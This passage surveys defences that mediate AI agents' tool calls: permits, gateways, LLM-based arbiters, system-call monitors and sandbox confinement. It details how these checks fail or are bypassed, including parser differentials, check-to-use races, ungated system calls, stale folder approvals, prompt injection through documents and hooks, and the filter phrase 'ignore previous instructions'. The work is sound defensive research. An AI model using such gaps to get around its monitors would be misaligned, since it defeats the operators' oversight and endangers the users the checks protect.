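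In Fatmi's example, one request is to deploy the payments service to "prod" and another is to release it to "production". Both become the same action with the same digest. A program that decides from the original requests may give different answers to two texts that mean the same thing. It can still give the same answer to the same text every time, so Fatmi's claim that such decisions cannot be deterministic goes too far.

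Fatmi also includes a plain English sentence among the equivalent requests. Sorting fields and replacing listed synonyms are easy to specify and test, but a program that interprets free text can misunderstand it. The shop would do better to accept only structured refund requests.

A standard form can also merge requests that should remain separate. In Fatmi's trace, two e-mails have the same digest although one ends with an extra space. That is harmless in an e-mail, but a trailing space can matter in a password or a file name. If the standard form drops a difference that the tool acts on, one permit covers two actions. The tool should therefore receive the standard form, so that the dropped difference cannot affect what it does.

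Fatmi tested Faramesh on one Apple M1 computer, with simulated tools. None of the 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded, nor did any of the 10,000 calls through a different client library, the 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new action or the 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds.

Another of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with those results. Fatmi defines Faramesh's "coverage" as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit, and reports a value of 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, so the measure may count attempts that the tools refused. As published, the figure doesn't confirm complete mediation.

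### When the kernel and the tool read different calls

A standard form helps only if the tool acts on it. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) shows that a checker and a tool can read the same JSON text as two different calls, because the JSON standard leaves some choices to each parser. In the shop, the kernel might read and approve a refund of 40 dollars while the tool reads and pays 400. The log would show only the approved 40. The outcome resembles the file-name races in system call wrappers, but here nobody changes the text after the check.

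If the kernel and the tool both hash the original text, their digests match even though they interpret it differently, so the check misses the difference. If each hashes the values it parsed instead, the digests differ and the tool refuses the refund.

As a remedy, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested parsing each call once, including any JSON text inside an argument, and keeping only the fields in the tool's approved description. The tool then receives this parsed call instead of the original text. If the call crosses a network, the checker seals it together with its identifier so nobody can change it on the way. This stopped all 7,412 inputs they had built to cause disagreement, as well as their complete attacks. Checking the parsed call but forwarding the original text did not help, because the tool had to interpret that text again.

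### A confirmation that covers every argument

People often approve an action after seeing only a summary of it, which could hide a serious problem in the call. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models invented customer profiles, a task that did not require the profiles, and an untrusted memo claiming that the tool call had to include personal details. In 60 of 120 sessions, the model copied at least one protected detail into the arguments. This happened in 40 of the 90 sessions in which the prompt had told the model to limit or avoid sharing such data. The calls were well-formed and used the intended tool, so approving the tool by name would not have prevented the disclosure.

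Dong and colleagues' monitor inspects the arguments before the tool runs. If a person must confirm the call, the monitor binds the confirmation to the SHA-256 digest of the complete call and to a list of approved fields. Suppose `send_refund` also accepts a note to the customer, and a manager approves 40 dollars with the note "Sorry for the delay". If the note is later changed to mention the customer's income, the digest no longer matches and the approval is void. Google's ADK lacked such a comparison when it accepted forged confirmations.

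Dong and colleagues ran two tests on calls from 12 existing sessions. In one, the monitor blocked all 12 calls that copied profile data. In the other, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and ran all three authorized ones. They report no test in which a call changed after a person had confirmed it. The binding should work because of how digests work, but a programming error could still defeat it.

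The order of operations can cause such an error, because the monitor can also remove or transform fields. The shop must compute the digest after these changes and show the manager every field of the final version. If the screen shows only the amount, the manager also approves a note they haven't read, because the digest covers both.

### Agenra's proved core and the code around it

*Agenra* puts its decisions in a core written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. Its approvals are stricter than ones tied only to a digest of the arguments, because a permit records the operation, the exact values and which stored result each value came from. If the agent recomputes a summary and gets the same words, it needs a new approval. This may annoy the reviewer, but it means that approval for an address from the company directory doesn't cover an identical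 address from a stranger's e-mail.

When the agent proposes a call that needs approval, Agenra does the following:

1. It looks for an unused permit that matches the call and refuses the call if there is none.
2. It evaluates the rest of the policy. If the policy denies or pauses the call, the permit remains unused.
3. If the policy allows the call, the Lean core uses up the permit and reduces the remaining quota.
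4. Python runs the tool. If the tool fails, the permit and the quota stay spent.

The resulting theorem states that every protected call the system sends has passed the policy and used up a matching permit from the same task. No permit can release two calls. The paper gives a written proof of the full theorem, and Lean checks parts of it, including that the core uses up the permit before the call goes out.

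A separate quota limits repeated actions even when each has a new permit. In a test application that sends a report, raising the quota from one message to two allowed a second message with its own new approval. With a quota of one, the application would have blocked the second message even if a reviewer had approved it. The application also rejected reused approvals and counted failed sends toward the quota.

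Lean's proofs do not cover everything on which a refund would depend:

- Python translates the policy and the calls for Lean, and it must then run exactly the operation and arguments that Lean checked. If a bug turns 40 into 400 after the check, the core has still behaved as proved.
- The Lean compiler, its runtime software and the exchange of messages with Python must work correctly.
- Developers must declare each tool's effects truthfully. In one test, a tool's description listed fewer effects than the tool had, and the monitor allowed a deletion that nobody had declared.
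- The application must issue approvals only when an authorized person has given them.
- No other Python code may interfere with the process. Agenra's protection inside it relies on the identity of Python objects, which doesn't isolate hostile code.
- The formal results assume one call at a time. A lock in the software prevents overlapping calls.
- An outside service may perform an action twice, even if Agenra sends the request only once.

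The proved core is still valuable because it has to use up permits and quotas correctly through denials and failures, and SoundGate's development turned up two errors in this kind of logic. In local tests, complete workflows of three to five calls took a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core, up to about twice as long as with a Python version. Agenra's trials with live models took place before the tested policy included exact-call approval, so they provide no evidence about the permits.

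### Running the function or checking a carried permit

After the kernel allows a refund, it can run `send_refund` itself and return only the result. The allow decision stays inside the kernel as a record, so the caller has nothing to steal or alter. Agent OS Kernel's `submit` function works this way inside the agent's process, and a gateway does the same in a separate process. But the kernel must then contact every tool and hold the necessary keys, and each tool adds code to a component that should stay small enough to verify.

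The alternative is to give the caller a permit and let the tool check it. The kernel can stay small, and another team or company can run the tool. A direct call from `close_complaint` to `send_refund` also fails because it has no permit. Fatmi requires tools to reject calls without a valid permit but elsewhere describes this check as an optional extra layer. The shop can't skip it here, because without it anyone who can reach the tool can issue refunds.

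If tools share a MAC key, every tool that can verify a permit can also create one. For example, if the order lookup tool and `send_refund` use the same key, an attacker who takes over the lookup tool can approve refunds. Each tool should have its own key, or the kernel can use digital signatures, signing permits with a private key while the tools verify them with a public key that cannot create signatures.

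The other new problem is theft, because the permit passes through the caller's memory and perhaps its logs. The possible damage depends on what the permit covers. Ecosyste.ms' *agent-kernel* (2026) reproduces the description of a small open-source library, unrelated to Agent OS Kernel. The library's tokens have a MAC, an expiry time and optional constraints, and an operator can revoke them. Each token names a user and a capability, but the caller supplies the arguments later. If the shop issued such a token for a 40-dollar refund without constraining the amount, it would also work for a 400-dollar refund. The developers warn that this early version isn't ready for real authentication in production.

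*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes a format for permits that each cover only one call. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, and is not itself a standard. The draft expires on 28 February 2027, and Das notes that pending patent applications cover some of its concepts. Each permit contains a digest of the proposed action, version numbers for policy and revocation, and the name of the one component that may carry out the action. Immediately before the tool runs, that component checks the permit against the actual call, then uses it up. In Das's refund example, a permit for 12.00 must not authorize 1,200.00.

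Under these rules, a stolen permit can't be used for another amount or with another tool. Naming the component also prevents replay across servers. If the shop runs `send_refund` on two servers that keep separate lists of used numbers, a permit that doesn't name a server could work once on each.

A thief can still use the permit for the approved call, because Das's pseudocode doesn't check who presents it. The refund goes to the right customer, so the thief gains little. But the thief may receive the tool's reply, and the honest caller is refused and might request another refund. The tool could require callers to prove their identity, but this doesn't help if the thief is hostile code in the caller's own process. A permit that expires quickly leaves less time for theft, and the one in Das's example lasts nine seconds.

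The pseudocode has two further weaknesses. It hashes the standard form of the arguments but passes the original arguments to the tool. If those are still unparsed text, the tool may interpret them as a different call from the one the pseudocode checked. It also treats using up the permit and running the tool as one indivisible step. A database can do this for its own records, but it can't undo a payment that an outside provider has accepted, so the shop would still need *PACE*'s rule for retries.

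For the shop's few tools, letting the kernel run the function is simpler. A carried permit is worth the extra work when someone else operates the tool, or when the kernel should not hold the tool's keys. Neither design covers other routes to the payment provider. Das requires every route to an effect, including web requests, browsers and shell commands, to either enforce the same check or be unable to produce the effect. The draft gives no method for finding those routes.

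## Anima OS: counting every path to a tool

A permit or a gateway protects refunds only if no other path leads to the payment provider, so someone has to find all the paths. In *Governed MCP*, Son tried to do this for Anima OS, an experimental operating system. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Son claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through a central check. Son withdrew that claim in a July revision and listed 59 paths, six of which reach a resource without going through the check.

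The check itself is a gateway inside the operating-system kernel, out of reach of hostile code in an agent's process.

### Agents that cannot make system calls

Anima OS runs agents as WebAssembly, a program format designed for running untrusted code safely. A WebAssembly program cannot open a file or contact the network on its own. It has to declare the outside functions it needs, called host functions, and the system connects them when it loads the program. Wasmtime's *Security*, part of the documentation for a widely used WebAssembly runtime, explains that such code has no direct access to system calls and can interact with the outside only through the functions connected to it.

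If the shop's agent ran on Anima OS, a refund would go as follows:

1. The agent's code calls the host function `mcp_call_tool` with the name `send_refund` and the arguments.
2. Control passes to the operating-system kernel, where the gateway evaluates the call.
3. If the gateway allows the call, the operating-system kernel runs the tool and returns the result. Otherwise the agent gets a refusal.

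The agent's code can't read or write the gateway's memory, so it can't replace the check or change the verdict. The operating-system kernel contains a function that runs tools without a check, but only other code in the kernel can call it.

All of this depends on the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code, because a compiler bug may let an agent reach memory outside its sandbox. Anima OS uses Cranelift, which Wasmtime also uses. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) announced fixes for 12 security problems, two of them critical. Both critical flaws could let code escape the sandbox, and one was in Cranelift.

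That flaw would not have affected Anima OS, which runs on x86-64 processors. According to JuliaLang's security advisory *Wasmtime*, it affected Cranelift only on aarch64, the 64-bit ARM design. But *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) reports that the team found a significant set of flaws in three weeks with tools based on language models, so more will probably turn up. An agent that escaped the sandbox would have a route that doesn't appear in any list of host functions.

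### Six layers and a language model

The gateway puts each call through six layers, and a denial at any layer stops the call:

1. The call must match the tool's declared format.
2. The agent's trust level must be high enough for the tool. An agent of unknown origin cannot use the shell, for example.
3. The agent must stay within its limit on the rate of calls.
4. A text filter looks for known signs of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions".
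5. A language model judges whether the call is dangerous.
6. The call must satisfy twelve fixed rules, one of which stops the least trusted agents from sending data to private network addresses.

In the fifth layer, the gateway prompts the model to assess whether the call is dangerous, harmful or a privacy violation. The gateway reads the scores that the model gives to two possible next words, such as "Safe" and "Dangerous", instead of having it write out an answer. It then converts the scores into probabilities and refuses the call if the probability of "Dangerous" is above 0.9. Between 0.7 and 0.9, it records a warning and passes the call to the last layer.

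If the model is unavailable, the gateway fails closed, meaning it refuses every tool call. This would stop the shop's harmless order lookups along with its refunds. In the published algorithm, the refusal also ends the evaluation before the gateway writes a log record, although Son says the gateway logs every decision. An administrator investigating the outage might therefore find no record of the refused calls.

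Failing closed doesn't help when the model is present but wrong. Anima OS loads the model from a file without checking a signature or a hash. If somebody replaced the file with a model that rates everything as safe, the fifth layer would approve every call and the gateway wouldn't shut down.

### How 123 paths became 59

For the first count, Son started from the 15 host functions that Anima OS had at the time. A program went through each function's argument types and error branches and listed a path for each place where the function could cause a side effect. This gave 123 paths, or about eight per function. A counter in the checking function then recorded each path that passed through it, and the test succeeded if every path passed through exactly once.

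The list was the weakness because it came from the interface that the gateway was built to guard. A route outside that interface could not appear on the list, so the test could not catch it. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested every possible call to the decorated `send_refund` but never looked at the nightly retry job.

The revised count covers three kinds of entrance to the system:

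| Entrance | Total | Goes through the gateway | Read-only, or touches nothing the gateway governs | Reaches a resource without the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host functions for WebAssembly agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Son calls an entrance "governed" if the gateway decides on the call before it can have a side effect. For each of the 20 tools, the test obtained the gateway's decision without running the tool. Seven of the system calls go through the gateway in the usual way, and Son describes an eighth as "self-gated".

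Three host functions and two system calls are "read-only" entrances, which return information and change nothing. Five more system calls are "pure", meaning they touch no resource the gateway is supposed to protect. The total of 43 governed paths excludes all ten.

An "ungated" entrance reaches a protected resource without going through the gateway. The six ungated entrances are the system calls `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Judging by their names, they store and retrieve data and exchange messages. Son plans to put them behind the gateway at a later stage of development.

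WebAssembly agents cannot make system calls directly, so the shop's agent could not use these six calls to avoid the check. Programs that run natively in ring 3, the processor mode for ordinary software, can make them. If the shop ran its retry job as a native program, the job could store data or send messages without the gateway's permission. Son therefore now claims complete mediation only for the host functions and the MCP tools.

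### What a reader can do with the narrower claim

The later count of 59 paths covers more of the system than the earlier count of 123. The earlier count included many branches within 15 functions. The later one counts each function once and adds the tools and the system calls.

About 73% of the 59 entrances go through the gateway, but such percentages mean little because Son could raise them by splitting the governed functions into branches again. An attacker also needs only one unguarded entrance.

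The names of the six system calls are much more useful than the claim "100% mediated", which an administrator can only accept or reject. Knowing the names, an administrator can keep native programs off the machine or check whether the ones already there use those calls. Other researchers can also look for a seventh. The withdrawal is some evidence that Son looked harder the second time, though nobody else appears to have repeated the count.

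The developer also has to check what each entrance labelled read-only returns before deciding whether to leave it ungoverned. A function that only lists the available tools is harmless, but one that returned the shop's fraud files would disclose protected data, even though it too would be read-only.

The count also covers only entrances, so it misses calls made inside a tool. If the shop installed `close_complaint` as a tool, it would appear as one governed path, even though the refund call inside it would go unchecked. A source-code search like the one by Zhang and colleagues can find such a call, but it needs a list of sensitive operations, which an enumeration of entrances can help compile.

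Every new host function, tool or system call makes the list out of date. The shop could make its build fail whenever an entrance has no label, so that a colleague who adds an entrance has to classify it before the build will pass.

The gateway is also hard to separate from a program much larger than Anderson's third requirement allows. It shares its privileges with the entire Anima OS kernel, which has about 194,000 lines of Rust. Rust prevents many memory errors, but a serious bug anywhere in that code could still disable the gateway. Son places such bugs outside the threat model, which is a common choice in research. The count therefore shows which entrances lead to the gateway, but not whether the gateway is safe from the code around it.

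### Wrong answers from a check that always runs

Son also wrote 101 tool calls to test how well the gateway decides, and labelled 37 of them dangerous and 64 harmless. The gateway refused 30 of the dangerous calls and allowed seven. It also refused nine of the harmless ones.

Two measures describe such a result. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct, here 30 of 39, or 77%. Recall is the share of dangerous calls that the gateway refused, here 30 of 37, or 81%. F1 combines the two into one number:

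F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.789

A check that makes no mistakes has an F1 score of 1, and a check that catches nothing dangerous scores 0. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a gateway cannot score well by refusing almost nothing. F1 does not count the harmless calls that the gateway correctly allowed.

The seven dangerous calls did not get around the gateway. They went through all six layers, and the gateway gave the wrong answer.

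Son then removed only the language model layer, which lowered F1 to 0.357. With 37 dangerous calls in the set, the only plausible breakdown is 10 caught, 27 missed and nine harmless calls refused. The model therefore accounted for about two thirds of the dangerous calls that the full gateway caught. The false alarms probably came from the fixed rules, since removing the model did not reduce them.

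Without the model, the same 43 entrances lead to the gateway, but the gateway misses 27 dangerous calls instead of seven. Evaluating the system therefore requires both the path count, to check whether any calls avoid the gateway, and the F1 score, to measure how accurately the gateway classifies the calls it receives.

The text filter contributed nothing on this set, since F1 rose slightly, to 0.805, when Son removed it and kept the model. The filter may still be useful against attacks that the 101 calls don't represent.

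Two of Son's examples suggest why the model helps and where it fails. It flagged a command to overwrite the boot disk with zeros as dangerous, although the text filter had no pattern for it. But it allowed a command that hid every file in a website's directory by renaming them. Renaming files is usually harmless, and the model did not detect the effect it would have in that directory.

A refund of 900 euros on a 90-euro order is a similar case, because the model has no record of what the customer paid. The shop would still need its exact refund rule.

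The test is small, and the same person built the gateway, wrote the calls and decided which were dangerous. In the first version, Son reported a similar F1 of 0.773, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.656 to 0.870. The exact score is therefore uncertain, but the drop without the model is too large to be due to chance. No outside attackers have tried to defeat the gateway in a formal test.

### The cost of asking a model

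Without the model, the gateway adds an average of 11.3 microseconds to a call, including the log record. The text filter takes 7.5 of these. The model takes far longer:

| Model | Time for one decision |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 332 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 358 ms |
| Mistral 7B | 556 ms |

Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, took 851 to 1,142 milliseconds on the same hardware, partly because it generates its verdict as text.

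These times come from running the models in ordinary software, outside Anima OS. Inside Anima OS, a decision took about 2.6 seconds on average in a test with 260 other prompts. Anima OS processes a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at about 79 milliseconds each, whereas ordinary software processes many tokens together. The first version gave 65 milliseconds per decision, but Son now explains that this was roughly the time for one token.

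A customer would hardly notice an extra 2.6 seconds before a refund, but if every lookup needed the model, an agent that looks up 50 orders would wait more than two minutes. Agents that share one model also have to queue for it.

### Changes after the check, and other exclusions

Son excludes cases where concurrent execution lets a call's arguments change between the check and the action. For example, the gateway may approve a file path as text, but something else running at the same time can redirect the path before the tool resolves it, as with the symbolic links that defeated Janus. Son considers this gap closed if the agent runs in a single thread. WebAssembly's *Security* confirms that the format does not prevent such races.

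Moving a check into the operating-system kernel does not by itself close the gap between check and use. Unlike Linux's security hooks, the gateway in Anima OS checks the text of the request, before the tool has found the file. It may also take seconds between reading the arguments and allowing the call, far longer than Watson's attackers needed.

The gateway evaluates calls but does not inspect memory that agents share. One agent could read a customer's file with permission and leave the contents in shared memory, and a second agent could send them out in a call that looks harmless. Son also leaves out information that leaks through the timing or size of calls. The gateway does not yet check what tools return, so an instruction hidden in a complaint would reach the model, and the gateway would check only the resulting tool calls.

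So far, the gateway works with Anima OS's own MCP server, and connecting it to outside servers over HTTP is future work. To protect refunds with it today, the shop would have to rewrite `send_refund` as an Anima OS tool and move the payment key there.

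## Checks below the tool layer: AgentBouncer, Kairos and process confinement

Gateways, permits and approval gates all base their decisions on the call that an agent declares. Suppose a developer at the shop asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in the refund code. The agent calls its shell tool to run `python3 run_tests.py`, and the policy allows it because running tests is part of the job. Once the command starts, it can do anything its operating-system account permits. If somebody has tampered with a test file, the tests may read the payment key from disk and contact the payment provider, even though the tool call is unchanged.

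Logs kept at the tool layer have the same gap. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that they may miss what generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes do. But nearly everything these programs do to files and networks goes through system calls, so two recent designs put the check below the tools. AgentBouncer (November 2026) decides whether to allow individual system calls, and Kairos (October 2026) controls what leaves a virtual machine. Both teams cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that agents can do harm far outside their task.

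### How AgentBouncer decides on a system call

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, give the example of a tool called `validate_patch`. It checks a code change as advertised, then silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. With AgentBouncer, each system call the tool makes goes through these steps:

1. A seccomp filter makes the Linux kernel pass the call to AgentBouncer before carrying it out. AgentBouncer runs outside the container that holds the tools.
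2. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation, a resource and an access mode, such as opening `/dev/null` for writing.
3. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current run.
4. It consults a preset profile of 60 patterns that are always allowed, such as running programs from `/bin`.
5. It checks whether an earlier approval covers a whole folder that contains the resource.
6. If nothing has settled the request, a language model called the arbiter decides.

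The arbiter receives the request, the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for that call. It refuses anything unsafe, and the less clearly the task needs an action, the more certain the arbiter must be that the action is safe. A refused request fails with a permission error, but the tool can continue its other work. In the example, the file survives and the agent still finishes its task.

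A system call that opens a connection shows only an address and a port, and encryption usually hides the data sent over the connection. AgentBouncer therefore permits connections only within the machine and to its own proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and submits each request's address, method and content to the same decision procedure.

### Attacks stopped, tasks completed and time added

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with real programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues. They delivered each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks: through an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, and code that runs with the project's tests. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both the agent and the arbiter.

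| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls it made fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, with fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | Tool calls, with a safety model | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
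| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

Llama Guard stopped about as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. Drift stopped none of the attacks that used a malicious tool or a poisoned project, because the harmful action never appeared in a tool call.

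The AgentSentinel results support checking actions before they execute. AgentSentinel kills a process after detecting a harmful event, but by then the full damage had happened in 24 attacks and part of the damage had happened in another 37.

AgentBouncer raised the average time per task by 79%, from 60 to 108 seconds, and the cost of language models by 38%, or $0.0036. A task produced about 28,000 decisions, of which the arbiter made only 7.8 on average. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the arbiter would have taken 25.5 hours per task.

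The arbiter also let through the attacks that succeeded. When Joos and Pradel removed it and refused everything outside the profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. Most of the 36 successful attacks involved steps that looked harmless on their own, such as reading a configuration file. Five of the 20 attempts to add malicious code to a shell's start-up file succeeded because the arbiter receives the request to write to the file but not the content to be written.

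Joos and Pradel used a fixed set of attacks and report no test in which an attacker adapted to the arbiter. The 10.59% therefore applies to known attacks and may be too optimistic for determined attackers.

### Changed arguments and widened permissions

Joos and Pradel discuss decisions that become outdated, but not arguments that change while a system call waits. AgentBouncer's design resembles the arrangement that the Linux manual page warns against for security decisions. If AgentBouncer lets the original call continue after reading a file name, it faces the race that Watson exploited. The arbiter takes about 3.3 seconds to decide, which gives an attacker ample time to change the name. The same problem could affect a connection's address and let a tool avoid the proxy. The evaluation includes no attack of this kind, so its results don't show whether AgentBouncer withstands one.

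*Sandlock* (2026), another system for confining agent code, closes this gap for network calls. Its supervisor copies the destination address once, checks that copy and uses it to make the connection itself.

Stored decisions carry a different risk. If an attacker overwrites a script after the arbiter has approved running it, AgentBouncer will let the changed script run. Joos and Pradel reply that the script still has to make new requests to cause harm, and that AgentBouncer decides on those too. But the reply doesn't cover requests that an earlier approval already permits.

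The arbiter may extend an approval to a whole folder. In one run, it allowed a harmless command to read a file about the processor and extended that approval to everything under `/sys`, where Linux exposes system settings. A malicious tool later read another setting there without a new decision. Stored permissions allowed two of the 36 successful attacks, including this one, which did little damage.

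At the shop, the arbiter might let the tests read a tax table and extend that permission to the whole folder, which also holds the payment key. Its instructions advise against widening permissions for folders with credentials, but it receives only the path, not a list of the folder's contents. The shop should keep the key elsewhere or add a rule to the profile that denies access to the key, since a deny rule overrides a widened permission. The default profile has no deny rules.

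### Kairos: holding an effect while the agent continues

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) addresses actions that are hard to judge when they happen. The first step of an attack may look like ordinary work until a later step reveals the attack, so Kairos can postpone its decision.

The agent runs unmodified in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. It can affect anything outside the microVM only through a shared working folder, the network or the user's terminal. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent both reach this boundary as file operations and network requests, so neither can avoid the check by taking a different route through the agent's software.

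For each effect on files or the network, the monitor has three choices:

- It refuses the effect if a rule forbids it.
- It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and its data may go to that destination.
- Otherwise, it defers the effect, and a decision oracle settles the matter later. The oracle is a language model in the tests, but it could be a person.

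Kairos puts deferred file changes in a separate layer that only the agent can see. A request that would change something external is held at a proxy, and the agent receives a stand-in reply. When a request fetches data, the agent needs the real answer, so Kairos decides whether to allow the request before sending it.

Hempel and colleagues give the example of an online guide that leads an agent to install a hook, which is a script that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the code:

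1. The hook doesn't come from a trusted source, so Kairos defers the change and keeps it out of the user's real files.
2. The agent continues and saves its work, which runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, and the policy refuses.
4. With this attempt on record, the oracle discards the hook.

Hempel and colleagues guarantee that every effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before its release, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even for a hostile agent if the virtual machine has no exit except through the monitor and the monitor works correctly. The model provider must also be trustworthy, because Kairos lets traffic to the provider through. Hempel and colleagues do not guarantee that the policy and the oracle release the right effects.

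### Why holding back an effect can enforce more

Schneider's result implies that a monitor that can only stop a program cannot ensure that every refund leads to a notice to the customer. Hempel and colleagues build on the edit automata of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005). These monitors can enforce more rules because they can also suppress an action and insert it later.

An edit automaton can hold the refund until the program submits the notice, then release both. If the program never submits the notice, the money stays in the shop's account.

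The program must be able to continue without the payment provider's real answer. One of the two released requests can also succeed without the other, since the provider may accept the refund just before the mail server fails. Kairos's prototype couldn't apply this rule without changes, because it keeps only one group of held effects open at a time, so the request to send the notice would force a decision on the refund first.

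Holding an effect can also mislead the agent. If the oracle refuses a refund, Kairos notifies the agent, but the stand-in reply stays in the agent's conversation. Kairos does not hold the agent's written answers, so the agent may already have told a customer that the money is on its way.

### What the Kairos benchmarks measured

Hempel and colleagues used AgentDojo and two extensions of it. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the agent without a defence, then the figure with Kairos.

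| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

On AgentDojo, a strict version of Kairos that refused every doubtful effect stopped about as many attacks as the full version but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, while deferral and the oracle allow more ordinary tasks to be completed. In the same test, CaMeL let through 0.2% of attacks, fewer than Kairos, but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks.

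Deferring effects lowered task success in AgentDyn under attack. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. In AutoDojo, the attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle wrongly treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so these figures don't test the virtual machine's boundary. Hempel and colleagues instead wrote an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. This let the policies use the tool's name and the role of each argument, which the real boundary doesn't supply. If the policies had only file operations and web requests to work from, they might defer more effects and leave harder decisions to the oracle. Hempel and colleagues measured the real boundary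 only for speed, where it added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request.

### The confinement ladder tested with SoundGate

A simpler approach is to remove every route except the one through the check. Khan tested this with SoundGate, which admits each dangerous action at most once and holds those that need approval. *Stop Means Stop* compares several ways to ensure that tools actually ask it:

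| Measure | How it works | What it covers | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrapper discipline | Developers put each dangerous tool behind a wrapper | Tools that have a wrapper | Any tool a developer forgets |
| Static checker | A program searches the source code for unwrapped calls | Direct calls to functions on its list | Functions chosen at runtime and third-party code |
| Network namespace | The Linux kernel gives a process its own network, here with no route off the machine | All network traffic leaving the machine | Files, shared memory and other local channels |
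| eBPF connection filter | The Linux kernel runs a small program when a process connects or sends data | Network traffic to any address except SoundGate's | Files, shared memory and other local channels |
| seccomp | A filter refuses chosen system calls | File writes, local sockets and shared memory, in Khan's profile | It can't permit one folder and refuse another |
| Landlock | A Linux security module limits which files a process can access | Writes outside the tool's own folder, in Khan's test | Reads, in that test, and channels other than files |

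The first two depend on developers, while the Linux kernel enforces the other four. If a developer forgets a wrapper and nothing confines the tool, the system fails open, so the refund goes out and SoundGate never receives a request to refuse or log. With a network namespace or an eBPF filter, the system fails closed, because the kernel blocks the tool's connection to the payment provider and the mistake shows up as an error.

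Khan ran SoundGate with all five Python frameworks inside a namespace. The repairs worked as before, and the Linux kernel refused an unwrapped tool's outside connection. To test channels other than the network, he had a stand-in tool try to write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory. Seccomp blocked all three attempts, which had succeeded without it. Landlock then allowed the tool to write in its own folder but refused writes elsewhere. Landlock uses Linux's security hooks, so it checks the file that the kernel has found instead of the text of its name.

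Khan recommends the eBPF filter where Linux supports it, because it leaves the network's layout unchanged. Some Linux versions may let programs connect through `io_uring`, a faster interface for input and output, without running the filter. Khan proposes blocking that interface with seccomp.

These limits also stop an approved refund if the tool has to send it. A process that can reach only SoundGate can't contact the payment provider, even after SoundGate returns "release". Khan's tests used scripted actions that needed no outside connection, so the problem didn't arise. The shop would need a separate process with the payment key and a route to the provider. That process would send a refund only after verifying its approval, and the nightly retry job would have to go through it too.

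### A permitted connection and a wrong refund

Once the shop permits connections to the payment provider, a system call monitor can't distinguish a refund of 90 euros from one of 900. Both requests go to the same address, and encryption hides the amount. A proxy that decrypts the request can read the amount, but it still needs the shop's records to determine what the customer paid.

There is another difficulty besides encryption. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that system calls have specified effects, whereas people describe tools in ordinary language and often leave their side effects undeclared. An agent asked to "clean up old records" may delete far more than the user meant, using only system calls that the program is allowed to make.

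*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two kinds of check in two phases. The system first checks the tool call against fixed rules and, in unclear cases, asks a language model whether the action fits the user's goal. It uses the result to derive a list of the files and network addresses the tool needs. It installs this list in the Linux kernel with eBPF before the tool starts, and the list also applies to every process the tool creates.

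For a refund, the first phase could check that the customer paid at least 90 euros. The second phase would let the tool contact only the payment provider. If the tool also tried to send the customer's data to another address, the second phase would block that connection.

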